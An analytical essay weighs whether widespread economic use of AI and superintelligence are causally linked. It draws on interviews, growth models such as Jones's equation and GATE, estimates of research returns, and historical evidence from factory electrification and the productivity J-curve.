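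In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that if models were really at AGI level, customers would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. Patel estimated that AI companies' actual revenue was about four orders of magnitude lower, and attributed the gap to models being nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers. In Patel's own business, for example, choosing the best clips from an interview transcript involves only text, and a model might score seven out of ten at it, but Patel still hired people because they improved with feedback over months and the model didn't.

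If Patel was right, wide use would follow soon after AGI, because employers would quickly adopt a true substitute for an employee. AI's inability to learn on the job would also be holding both back. A government would have to decide on its policy before AGI existed, because it would have little time afterwards.

Amodei agreed that nobody has AGI yet, but denied that missing ability explains all of the delay. He said that models' abilities are growing on one fast exponential, and that their spread through the economy is following on another. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Start-ups adopt such products many months before, say, a large food company does, even though any developer can set up Claude Code easily and he saw no reason for those at large enterprises to adopt it later. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and compliance officers have to approve the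 tool. Executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers then have to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

This is close to a controlled comparison because both companies can buy the same tool, so its shortcomings can't easily explain why one adopts it later. Patel accepted that such hurdles might cause a slight slowdown. However, the example shows a delay of months for a tool that helps programmers, which is weak evidence of how long a company would take to replace them.

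Patel's comparison with hiring also leaves out the differences between AI errors and human ones. Companies and courts have long experience of dealing with employees' mistakes. A company that runs 10,000 copies of one model has to work out who is responsible for their errors, and all the copies may make the same error at once. These are reasons to hesitate even if the AI is better than the people it would replace.

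Amodei expected that even powerful AI, which he called a "country of geniuses in a data center", would take time to sell. He thought it might multiply a developer's revenue by three to ten each year, and that revenue would reach trillions of dollars one or two years after the technology arrived, or five at most. Cures for diseases could take longer to reach everyone. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine.

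Patel then asked why Anthropic, if it expected such a system within a few years, wasn't buying far more computing power. Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres a year or two in advance and can go bankrupt if customers arrive late. Revenue of $10 billion reaches $1 trillion if it grows tenfold a year for two years, but only $250 billion if it grows fivefold a year. On Amodei's account, wide use would follow powerful AI by a few years, but the two are causally linked because uncertainty about customers limits what developers spend on frontier AI. The delay would also give governments a little time to act, though much less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

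### If the AI arrived in 2028

To see where these views differ, suppose that in January 2028 a developer has an AI that matches the best experts at all computer work and costs less than their wages. The last column lists results that would be hard to reconcile with each view. The people named have not committed themselves to this column, but it follows from their arguments.

| | What they would expect | What would count against it |
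|---|---|---|
| **Narayanan and Kapoor** | Many people try it, but most occupations change over decades, as institutions and laws adapt. | Hospitals, courts and ministries hand over most of their work within three years. |
| **AI Futures Project** | The developer uses it for AI research and soon has a superintelligence, while most workplaces have barely changed. | AI does all of a developer's research for years and progress hardly speeds up. |
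| **Patel in February 2026** | Employers buy it on an enormous scale almost at once. | The AI does the work well and cheaply, but for years most firms go on hiring people to do it. |
| **Amodei** | Developers' revenue grows several-fold each year and reaches trillions of dollars within about five years. | Revenue is still far below $1 trillion in 2034. |

The AI Futures Project could be right that AI will improve quickly in the laboratory while Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals will be slow to adopt it, at least for a while. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes models that improve quickly from an economy that still faces bottlenecks in deployment. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to then help remove those bottlenecks, while Narayanan and Kapoor think many of them would remain however much AI's design improved.

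### The dispute moves to AI research

On 13 November 2026, Patel announced a change of forecast. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. (Patel calls this superintelligence, although matching the best experts is a lower bar than far exceeding them.)

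Progress in mathematics was an important reason. AI became very good at well-defined problems whose answers people or computers can check, and Patel argues that much of AI research consists of such problems. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI developer mainly wants to know whether a new method produces a better model, which it can find out by running the experiment.

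In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still describes AI as worse than humans at almost everything, and says of GPT-6 that "it can't be my video editor". But Patel now thinks that AI with a narrow talent for AI research could produce in one year as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that this progress would supply the abilities AI still lacks. Shallow use is therefore still evidence that today's AI isn't AGI, but no longer evidence that AGI is far off. Patel used to expect wide use and AGI to arrive together, and is now close to the AI Futures Project's position that superintelligence may come first.

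Narayanan and Kapoor have been giving recursive self-improvement more attention. In 2025 they said little about it because they thought it couldn't overcome bottlenecks outside AI, though they conceded in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. Even so, Narayanan denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

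In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, which will measure AI's progress towards self-improvement, among other things. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles quickly, and cite Amodei's prediction of a century of progress in a few years. That criticism fits Amodei's essay better than his interview with Patel, in which he discussed the obstacles at length.

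Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform bottlenecks. In response to the objection that clinical trials will hold up AI-designed drugs, they want to ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make the trials faster. If such reforms succeed, their work could shorten the delay between capability and use that they predict.

Kapoor and colleagues are also testing whether AI can do AI research. In their first tests, frontier agents carried out open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, similarly argued that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, including how well a model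 predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

The rejected papers are good evidence that AI can't yet do everything a research scientist does, but they are weaker evidence on Patel's narrower claim. A developer doesn't need an AI to write a publishable paper if the AI can run thousands of experiments and find a cheaper way to train the next model. It is still unclear whether many such small discoveries would add up to the abilities that AI now lacks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. But Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil also sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

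### Would the economy give a warning?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued earlier, from about 2018 to 2021, about whether large economic effects would come before superintelligence. In 2018 Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that people could check against economic statistics, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output that grows at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has known.

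Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one. That system would already be very valuable, and many companies would compete to profit from it. The economy would therefore grow noticeably faster while AI was still somewhat short of superintelligence. In his view, wide use would come before superintelligence, and the same commercial effort would lead to both.

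Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expected a more abrupt change. He argued that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, but only humans went to the moon, so a modest improvement in a mind's design may make it enormously more capable. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas developers constantly try to make AI more useful and would be unlikely to leave such a large gain unexploited until the last moment.

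Yudkowsky also thought regulation would keep useful AI out of much of the economy. Governments have to approve self-driving cars before most people can buy them, but a developer could build a dangerous superintelligence without anyone's approval. He therefore thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could own a self-driving car. Kapoor and colleagues, who reject Yudkowsky's wider outlook, report that these cars still meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers. If governments delay useful products but have no comparable rules for laboratory research, their policies already treat deployment and the development of superintelligence separately, but they slow deployment, which worries Yudkowsky less.

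Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that people should not use gross domestic product (GDP) to judge how close dangerous AI is. In his view, the point of no return matters instead, because after it people can no longer do much to reduce the risk, and it could come before GDP accelerates. If a developer kept its best system for its own research and sold nothing the system made, national accounts would show little beyond the cost of the data centre. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, likewise separates the point of no return from the moment when AI affects the physical world.

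Kokotajlo still finds some economic data useful. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered AI companies' revenue as one way to estimate when AI will fully automate coding, although they prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers. Revenue can indicate how capable AI has become well before its effects are large enough to show in world output, but it doesn't reflect what a developer has built and not yet sold.

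Christiano's own forecast now leaves little time for economic changes to give warning of superintelligence. In the November 2026 interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the main short-term worry is the growing automation of AI development, which is also the route to superintelligence that the AI Futures Project describes.

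This doesn't refute the 2018 prediction, which was about the order of two changes in world output, not the date of superintelligence. But the prediction would be hard to fulfil if superintelligence arrived soon and transformed the economy quickly. Suppose 2029 is the first year in which world output doubles. For a four-year doubling to be completed before then, output would have to at least double between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. If it grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028.

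## What economic growth models say about the link

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether the economy would change noticeably before anyone built a superintelligence. Growth models express this kind of disagreement in equations. In these models, AI can help produce better AI in two ways. The first is by doing AI research inside one lab, on chips the lab already has, which requires hardly any customers. The second is by attracting investors, who pay for the additional chips and experiments that better AI needs because they expect AI to earn money in the wider economy. This second route therefore depends on wide use.

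### AI that improves itself

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research effort improves a technology. For AI software it reads:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the quality of the software, such as how much useful work it gets out of a given chip. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams may do the same work, and a second copy of an idea is nearly worthless. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers can make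 only once.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, where a value above 1 means progress speeds up.

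Suppose λ is 0.75 and software quality is doubling every six months when AI takes over the research. By the time the software is 16 times better, the extra research effort has multiplied the growth rate by 16^0.75, or 8. If β is 0.5, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas has divided it by 16^0.5, or 4, so progress is twice as fast as at the start. If β is 1, that difficulty has divided it by 16, so progress is half as fast.

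| Software quality | β = 0.5 (r = 1.5): doubling time at that point | Months since the start | β = 1 (r = 0.75): doubling time at that point | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 0 | 6 months | 0 |
| 16 | 3 months | 17 | 12 months | 35 |
| 256 | 1.5 months | 26 | 24 months | 104 |

Taken literally, the model implies that software in the first case becomes infinitely good after about 35 months, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Physical limits would stop this growth sooner, but nobody knows how much sooner.

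The initial speed of progress matters as well as the threshold. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. They think this could fall to a month or two once AI does all the research, because the chips that trained a model could then run a huge number of copies of it. If the first doubling took one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year even with r at 0.7. Progress would be slowing throughout, but it would still seem fast to a government.

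### Is the ratio above 1?

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test every proposed change. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a paper from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compares the number of tests with the improvement they produced. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. For computer vision, the median estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The medians for three other kinds of software are also above 1, but each is based on a single figure for average progress and a count of people publishing in the field. For the US economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3. Software research is therefore much closer to the threshold of 1 than research in general, and may well be past it.

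Newer estimates haven't settled the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that range from below 1 to above it, and warns that the data on both research effort and progress are poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most software progress may come from better training data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. If so, some apparent software progress depended on developers having more chips each year and would not continue with a fixed number of chips.

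In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson estimates about a 60% chance that self-improvement compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into that time. These are guesses informed by a model, and they are uncertain because the model's value of r is uncertain.

### Thorstad's objections

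In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes that it would then improve faster and faster until it far surpassed people. In one such model, by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. For example, researchers in 1960 fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

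Thorstad also argues that discoveries get harder to make as research proceeds, much as fish get harder to catch once the easy ones are gone from a pond. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

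The equation allows for this, since β measures how much harder ideas become to find. The outcome depends on whether AI's research effort can grow faster than the difficulty, and Thorstad's chip example suggests that it sometimes could. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which implies an r of around 5. Chips would still not improve explosively by themselves, because someone has to build the factories. The drug example is much less encouraging, and the estimates for AI software fall between the two.

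Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer, because an r above 1 over the past decade doesn't show that r will stay above 1 while software becomes a thousand times better. Still, a thousandfold gain doesn't require acceleration. Thorstad calculates that it would take twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. It would take five years at the six-month doubling time that Forethought estimates for today's software.

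That comparison treats software quality as if it were intelligence, and Thorstad rightly asks what such numbers mean. A model that costs a thousand times less to run isn't a thousand times more intelligent. Eth and Davidson count a new ability as one doubling of software quality if it raises AI's total mental output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This is a sensible way to measure research effort, but it doesn't show that the resulting AI would surpass the best humans at everything. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

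### GATE and the money for chips

In 2025 Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which models the second route. It has three parts that feed into one another.

The first part turns money into effective compute. Investors can buy chips, or pay for research into better chips or software. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only when someone builds new chips. Rapid expansion is expensive, partly because a new chip factory takes about two years to build, and about 30% of existing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

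The second part turns effective compute into work. The amount of training determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing used to run it determines how many "digital workers" do them. If automation begins in earnest at some level of training and is complete at 10,000 times that level, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks people were still doing at the start. Developers can also make up for some training by running a model for longer on each task. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times as much computing to run a model has the same effect as ten times as much training.

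In the third part, people and digital workers use machinery and natural resources to produce the world's output. An imaginary planner, who wants people to consume as much as possible over time, decides how much of that output to invest in more chips and research, which feeds back into the first part of the model.

The model's planner normally knows in advance that full automation is possible and how much computing it will take to automate every task. AI is deployed as soon as it is worthwhile, without the years of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in hospitals. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, the need for robots, and any technical progress outside AI. Leaving out that progress makes its growth estimates too low, while the other omissions probably make them too high.

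Potlogea and Ho (2025) find in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with their model's standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. The model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, because full automation would be worth a large part of the world's annual wage bill. For comparison, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Potlogea and Ho also tested a more cautious version, in which developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers can't change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

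Potlogea and Ho think GATE's standard result of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says that GATE's results are not Epoch's own forecasts, and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why actual investment is so far below the model's optimum, though they suggest that investors may be too cautious. The gap could equally exist because the model is wrong about something investors can see.

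In GATE, AI development doesn't require widespread use today, but somebody has to expect it. Epoch AI (2025) notes in its announcement of the model that investment rises before AI produces much of value, because investors anticipate later returns. If everyone believed that a ban on using AI at work would last forever, the planner in GATE would have no reason to train better models, and development would end. But a government could cap training and still allow use. Firms could keep deploying the AI they had, and could make it somewhat more capable by giving it more time to think.

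GATE does not model superintelligence. Once AI can do every task that people do, further training adds nothing in the model, and only the number of digital workers can grow. GATE also more or less rules out the laboratory loop. Software improves according to nearly the same equation as before, but R is the money that the planner spends on research, so it grows with the economy and not directly with the quality of the AI. Potlogea and Ho say that software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000%. GATE's designers assumed that AI needs the wider economy to improve, so the model can't be evidence for that claim.

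### Is research where the value lies?

Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for the economic route in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They calculate that research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half came from investment in capital such as machines and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. Employers also spend about twenty times more on labour overall than on research labour. An AI that could do any job would therefore create most of its value outside laboratories.

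They also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research. They judged that six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job required only abstract reasoning, but only one of the five most important tasks did. The other four required work such as handling tissue samples, operating equipment and directing long studies. They expect a "general automation explosion" that the public will notice years before AI transforms science, rather than an intelligence explosion in a data centre.

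This is a reasonable estimate of where the economic value is, but a developer might use its AI for research even if that produced little of the world's income. Progress toward superintelligence depends on how much the next model improves. An AI researcher also works mostly at a computer, and is probably easier to automate than someone who handles toxic samples. Recent progress in mathematics, which is almost pure reasoning, fits their account of which tasks are easiest for AI, but we can't infer from it whether AI research is more like mathematics or medicine.

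Their stronger argument is that a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit AI research. They note that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that researchers need more computing power to keep making software more efficient. If so, a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. To get more chips quickly, it would have to automate chip factories and their suppliers, and probably much of the rest of the economy.

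### The slowest tenth

Amdahl's law shows how much a bottleneck of this kind can hold back progress. If AI does a share s of some work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If s is 90%, making that share of the job ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 5.3, and making it a hundred times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 9.2. Even if AI did that share instantly, the whole job would be only ten times faster, because the remaining 10% would take as long as before.

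In an AI laboratory, the remaining tenth of the work might be waiting for training runs and deciding which results to trust. In an economy, it would include building houses, nursing patients and hearing court cases. The limit may be looser in the laboratory because nearly all the work is digital and one company can reorganise it without asking customers or regulators. Better AI may also take over some of the remaining tasks. If only 1% of the work stays slow, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times, though even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year.

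Nobody knows the size of this remaining share. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that published estimates for office work come from studies of how people spend their time now, which is different from how much of the work has to stay human. For AI research, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Ratings like these could show which tasks are holding the others back, but they aren't yet an estimate of s.

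*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that the growth of research capacity eventually depends on the slower of two processes: the growth of effective compute, which lets a developer run more AI researchers, and the decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper AI is therefore not enough on its own. For example, if an AI can't judge which experiments are worthwhile, running a million more copies of it would soon stop helping much.

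In an economy, the result also depends on what displaced workers do. Suppose 100 people each do one of 100 equally necessary tasks, and AI takes over 90 of the tasks. If everyone moves to the remaining ten tasks, ten people do each one, and output can rise tenfold, which matches the formula. If nobody moves, those tasks still have one worker each, and output doesn't rise.

In growth models, plenty of one task can usually make up for part of a shortage of another. With GATE's standard settings, unlimited digital workers on 90% of tasks would raise the economy's total labour input about 345-fold if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, and about 35-fold if they didn't. This helps explain why growth in GATE takes off so early. Jones and Tonetti also model an economy with "weak links", but base their settings on the history of automation. In an early version of their paper, faster growth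 made output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about automation. Jones and Tonetti assume it continues at something like the historical rate, while in GATE, AI automates all the remaining tasks once there is enough computing power.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Whether widespread AI deployment and superintelligence are causally separate depends mostly on how well more AI researchers can substitute for more chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra researchers are useless without more chips, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. Below 1, whichever is scarcer eventually limits progress. At 1 or above, a laboratory could in principle keep improving its software without more chips, provided ideas didn't become harder to find too quickly.

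Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, but they cite a figure of about 0.7 for workers and capital in American manufacturing. They calculate that a figure this low would end a software-only loop before AI became ten times more efficient. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed number of chips could support a growing number of them. That would ease the bottleneck, unless the useful experiments were always about as large as the biggest models.

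*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well research labor can substitute for computing power, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. The result depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If they do, the estimated elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so more researchers would achieve little without more chips. The alternative specification leaves a software-only explosion possible. Data on four companies over ten years are too limited to choose between the two, particularly since the figures for research computing and wages are uncertain.

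If research labor can substitute for chips, a developer needs outside money only until its AI can take over the research. Wide use and superintelligence would then have largely separate causes, and superintelligence could come first. But they would be harder to separate in policy than they look. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips, which might miss a developer making rapid progress on chips it already owns. Regulators would therefore need to know what was happening inside the company.

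If chips remain the bottleneck, superintelligence needs a great deal of investment, and the most obvious reason to invest is the prospect of wide use. A government seeking a military advantage might also pay for the chips. GATE can't represent this motive because its planner maximizes only consumption and the model has no competing companies or states. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes another possibility that such models omit, in which AI concentrates wealth and power so much that institutions break down and the expected growth never arrives.

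Economists can use these models to work out what would follow from a given elasticity or r, but not to determine either value for an AI that nobody has built. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test the most influential models as severely as climate models are tested. The link between research and chips can be tested more directly. The economists who studied the four firms plan to run randomised trials, which could show how much having fewer chips hinders a research team's progress.

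## What earlier technologies show about slow adoption and deliberate restraint

The planner in GATE deploys AI as soon as it is worthwhile. Few real technologies have spread so smoothly. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite electricity, which took about forty years to become the main source of power in American factories. Others cite some countries' refusal of nuclear power as evidence that societies can turn down a profitable technology. Slow adoption bears mainly on whether widespread AI use and superintelligence would arrive at different times, while deliberate refusal bears mainly on whether policy could allow one and block the other.

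### How factories switched to electricity

The economic historian Paul David made the comparison between computers and electricity famous in 1990, when economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) traces how slowly electric motors spread. Edison's first central power stations, built for lighting, opened in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors still accounted for well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it passed 50% only around 1920. According to the History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

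*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains what factory owners had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts carried power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. During the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so one department could run while the others stood idle. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production.

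The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, called unit drive. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed between them, and with no shafts overhead, cranes could move materials anywhere in the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

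Engineers therefore understood the main benefit almost two decades before it appeared in national statistics. By Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour worked rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919, then by 72% in the next ten. Unit drive was expensive because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's peak load. Together, the motors needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the same machines as a group. Some engineers were still defending group drive in 1926.

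### Was reorganisation the main obstacle?

Recent studies with more detailed data suggest that a shortage of cheap power caused much of the delay. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, both in counties near a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, labour productivity in the power-intensive industries had already gained an extra 4% by 1900 and about 11% by 1920. When the economists compared industries without regard to location, they found no clear gain until 1930, which is much closer to David's account.

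Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that factories were slow to adopt electricity mainly because it was expensive or unavailable, rather than because they needed to reorganise. Where power was cheap, factories changed their machinery and mix of workers within about ten years. By 1895, about a tenth of manufacturing patents already concerned electricity, so inventors weren't waiting for most factories to adopt it.

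Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by 10% relative to those that didn't. Extra machinery and power explain little of this gain, so Damron attributes it mostly to better factory layouts. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also more productive than those that kept some steam or water power.

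Damron's evidence on the delay agrees better with Fiszbein and colleagues. In other industries, a hydroelectric plant made factories more likely to electrify only if they were within about 30 kilometres of it. Corporations, which could raise money more easily, electrified more often than partnerships or individual owners. Steam-powered mills switched more readily than water-powered ones, which suggests that some owners held back because they had already invested in waterpower.

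Much of the gain from electrifying factories seems to have come from reorganising them, and much of the delay from waiting for power lines and finance. Most offices already have an internet connection, so the forty years are a poor guide to how long AI will take if they were spent mainly on building a grid, and a better one if they were spent mainly on working out how to rearrange factories.

Electricity also improved partly because people used it. Edison's company encouraged factories to buy motors because the motors would use power during the day, when few people needed lighting. The real price of electric power fell 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade, and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. David argues that a technology's improvement and its spread depend on each other. Superintelligence would not depend on widespread deployment in this way if a developer could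 improve AI mainly by using it in its own laboratory, as the AI Futures Project expects.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make a useful technology look like a failure for a while. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) points out that companies adopting a general-purpose technology (one used throughout the economy, such as steam or electricity) have to retrain staff and design new ways of working. This work costs money immediately, but national accounts mostly leave out the assets it creates.

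Suppose a company's 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. For one year, ten of them stop their normal work to redesign the company's procedures around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity, even if the new procedures are worth the missing $1 million. The next year, all ten are back to their normal work and output reaches $11 million. The recorded rise is 22%, which exaggerates the improvement because the previous year's figure didn't include the work on the procedures. On a graph, measured productivity dips below its true level and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

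Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they attribute the difference to assets that accountants haven't counted. In the published version of their paper (2021), they calculate that counting such assets for computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The method relies on investors valuing companies correctly, so it would overstate these assets during a stock market bubble.

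The early dip in productivity can be a real loss as well as a measurement error. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that firms deploying AI became significantly less productive at first and gained only later. Unfinished goods piled up, and the firms bought robots and shed workers. Early adopters that survived these losses eventually grew faster on average, but that average excludes the firms that failed, so it overstates what a firm could have expected when it started. The data also predate ChatGPT, and a factory's AI system may be much harder to install than a chatbot.

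The J-curve makes poor productivity figures hard to interpret, because a technology that will never repay its costs also produces a dip. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some economists think AI's promise is unfounded. Economists can use the figures to distinguish that view from the J-curve explanation only if the second half of the J fails to appear, which could take many years to establish.

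### Do countries gain more from inventing or from spreading?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies similar reasoning to the rise and fall of great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Ding argues that a country gains more by spreading general-purpose technologies through its whole economy than by dominating the newest industries, which many accounts treat as the way to get ahead. He says this requires a large supply of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

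In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in the new chemical industry. But the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across many American industries. In the 1980s, Japanese companies beat American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. The United States stayed ahead, in Ding's view because it used computers more widely.

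If Ding is right, a government that wants national power has a good reason to promote AI use, as China does in its AI Plus plan, and less reason to race for the most capable model. Rivalry between states would then speed up the spread of AI more than the development of superintelligence. But none of the technologies Ding studied could invent its own successor. When one country led in machine tools, others had years to copy them. If a superintelligence could do its own research, the country that built it might pull further ahead before others caught up, and Ding's cases don't cover that possibility.

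### Why AI may spread faster, and why it may not

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 American plants surveyed used any AI in 2021. The plants that used AI tended to have cloud computing already, while older computer systems on the premises were not associated with AI use in the same way. AI doesn't need a new wire to every factory, but cloud computing may have helped plants adopt it, somewhat as a nearby hydroelectric plant helped factories adopt electricity. Alternatively, plants with better managers may simply have bought both cloud computing and AI.

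AI is also cheap to start using. A mill owner had to pay for motors and wiring upfront, while a small firm can subscribe to a chatbot for a month and then cancel. AI prices are also falling much faster than electricity prices did. In David's figures, electricity prices fell by at most 10% a year, a rate at which they halve in six to seven years. The DeepMind researchers estimate that the cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of four a year, which would mean it halves every six months.

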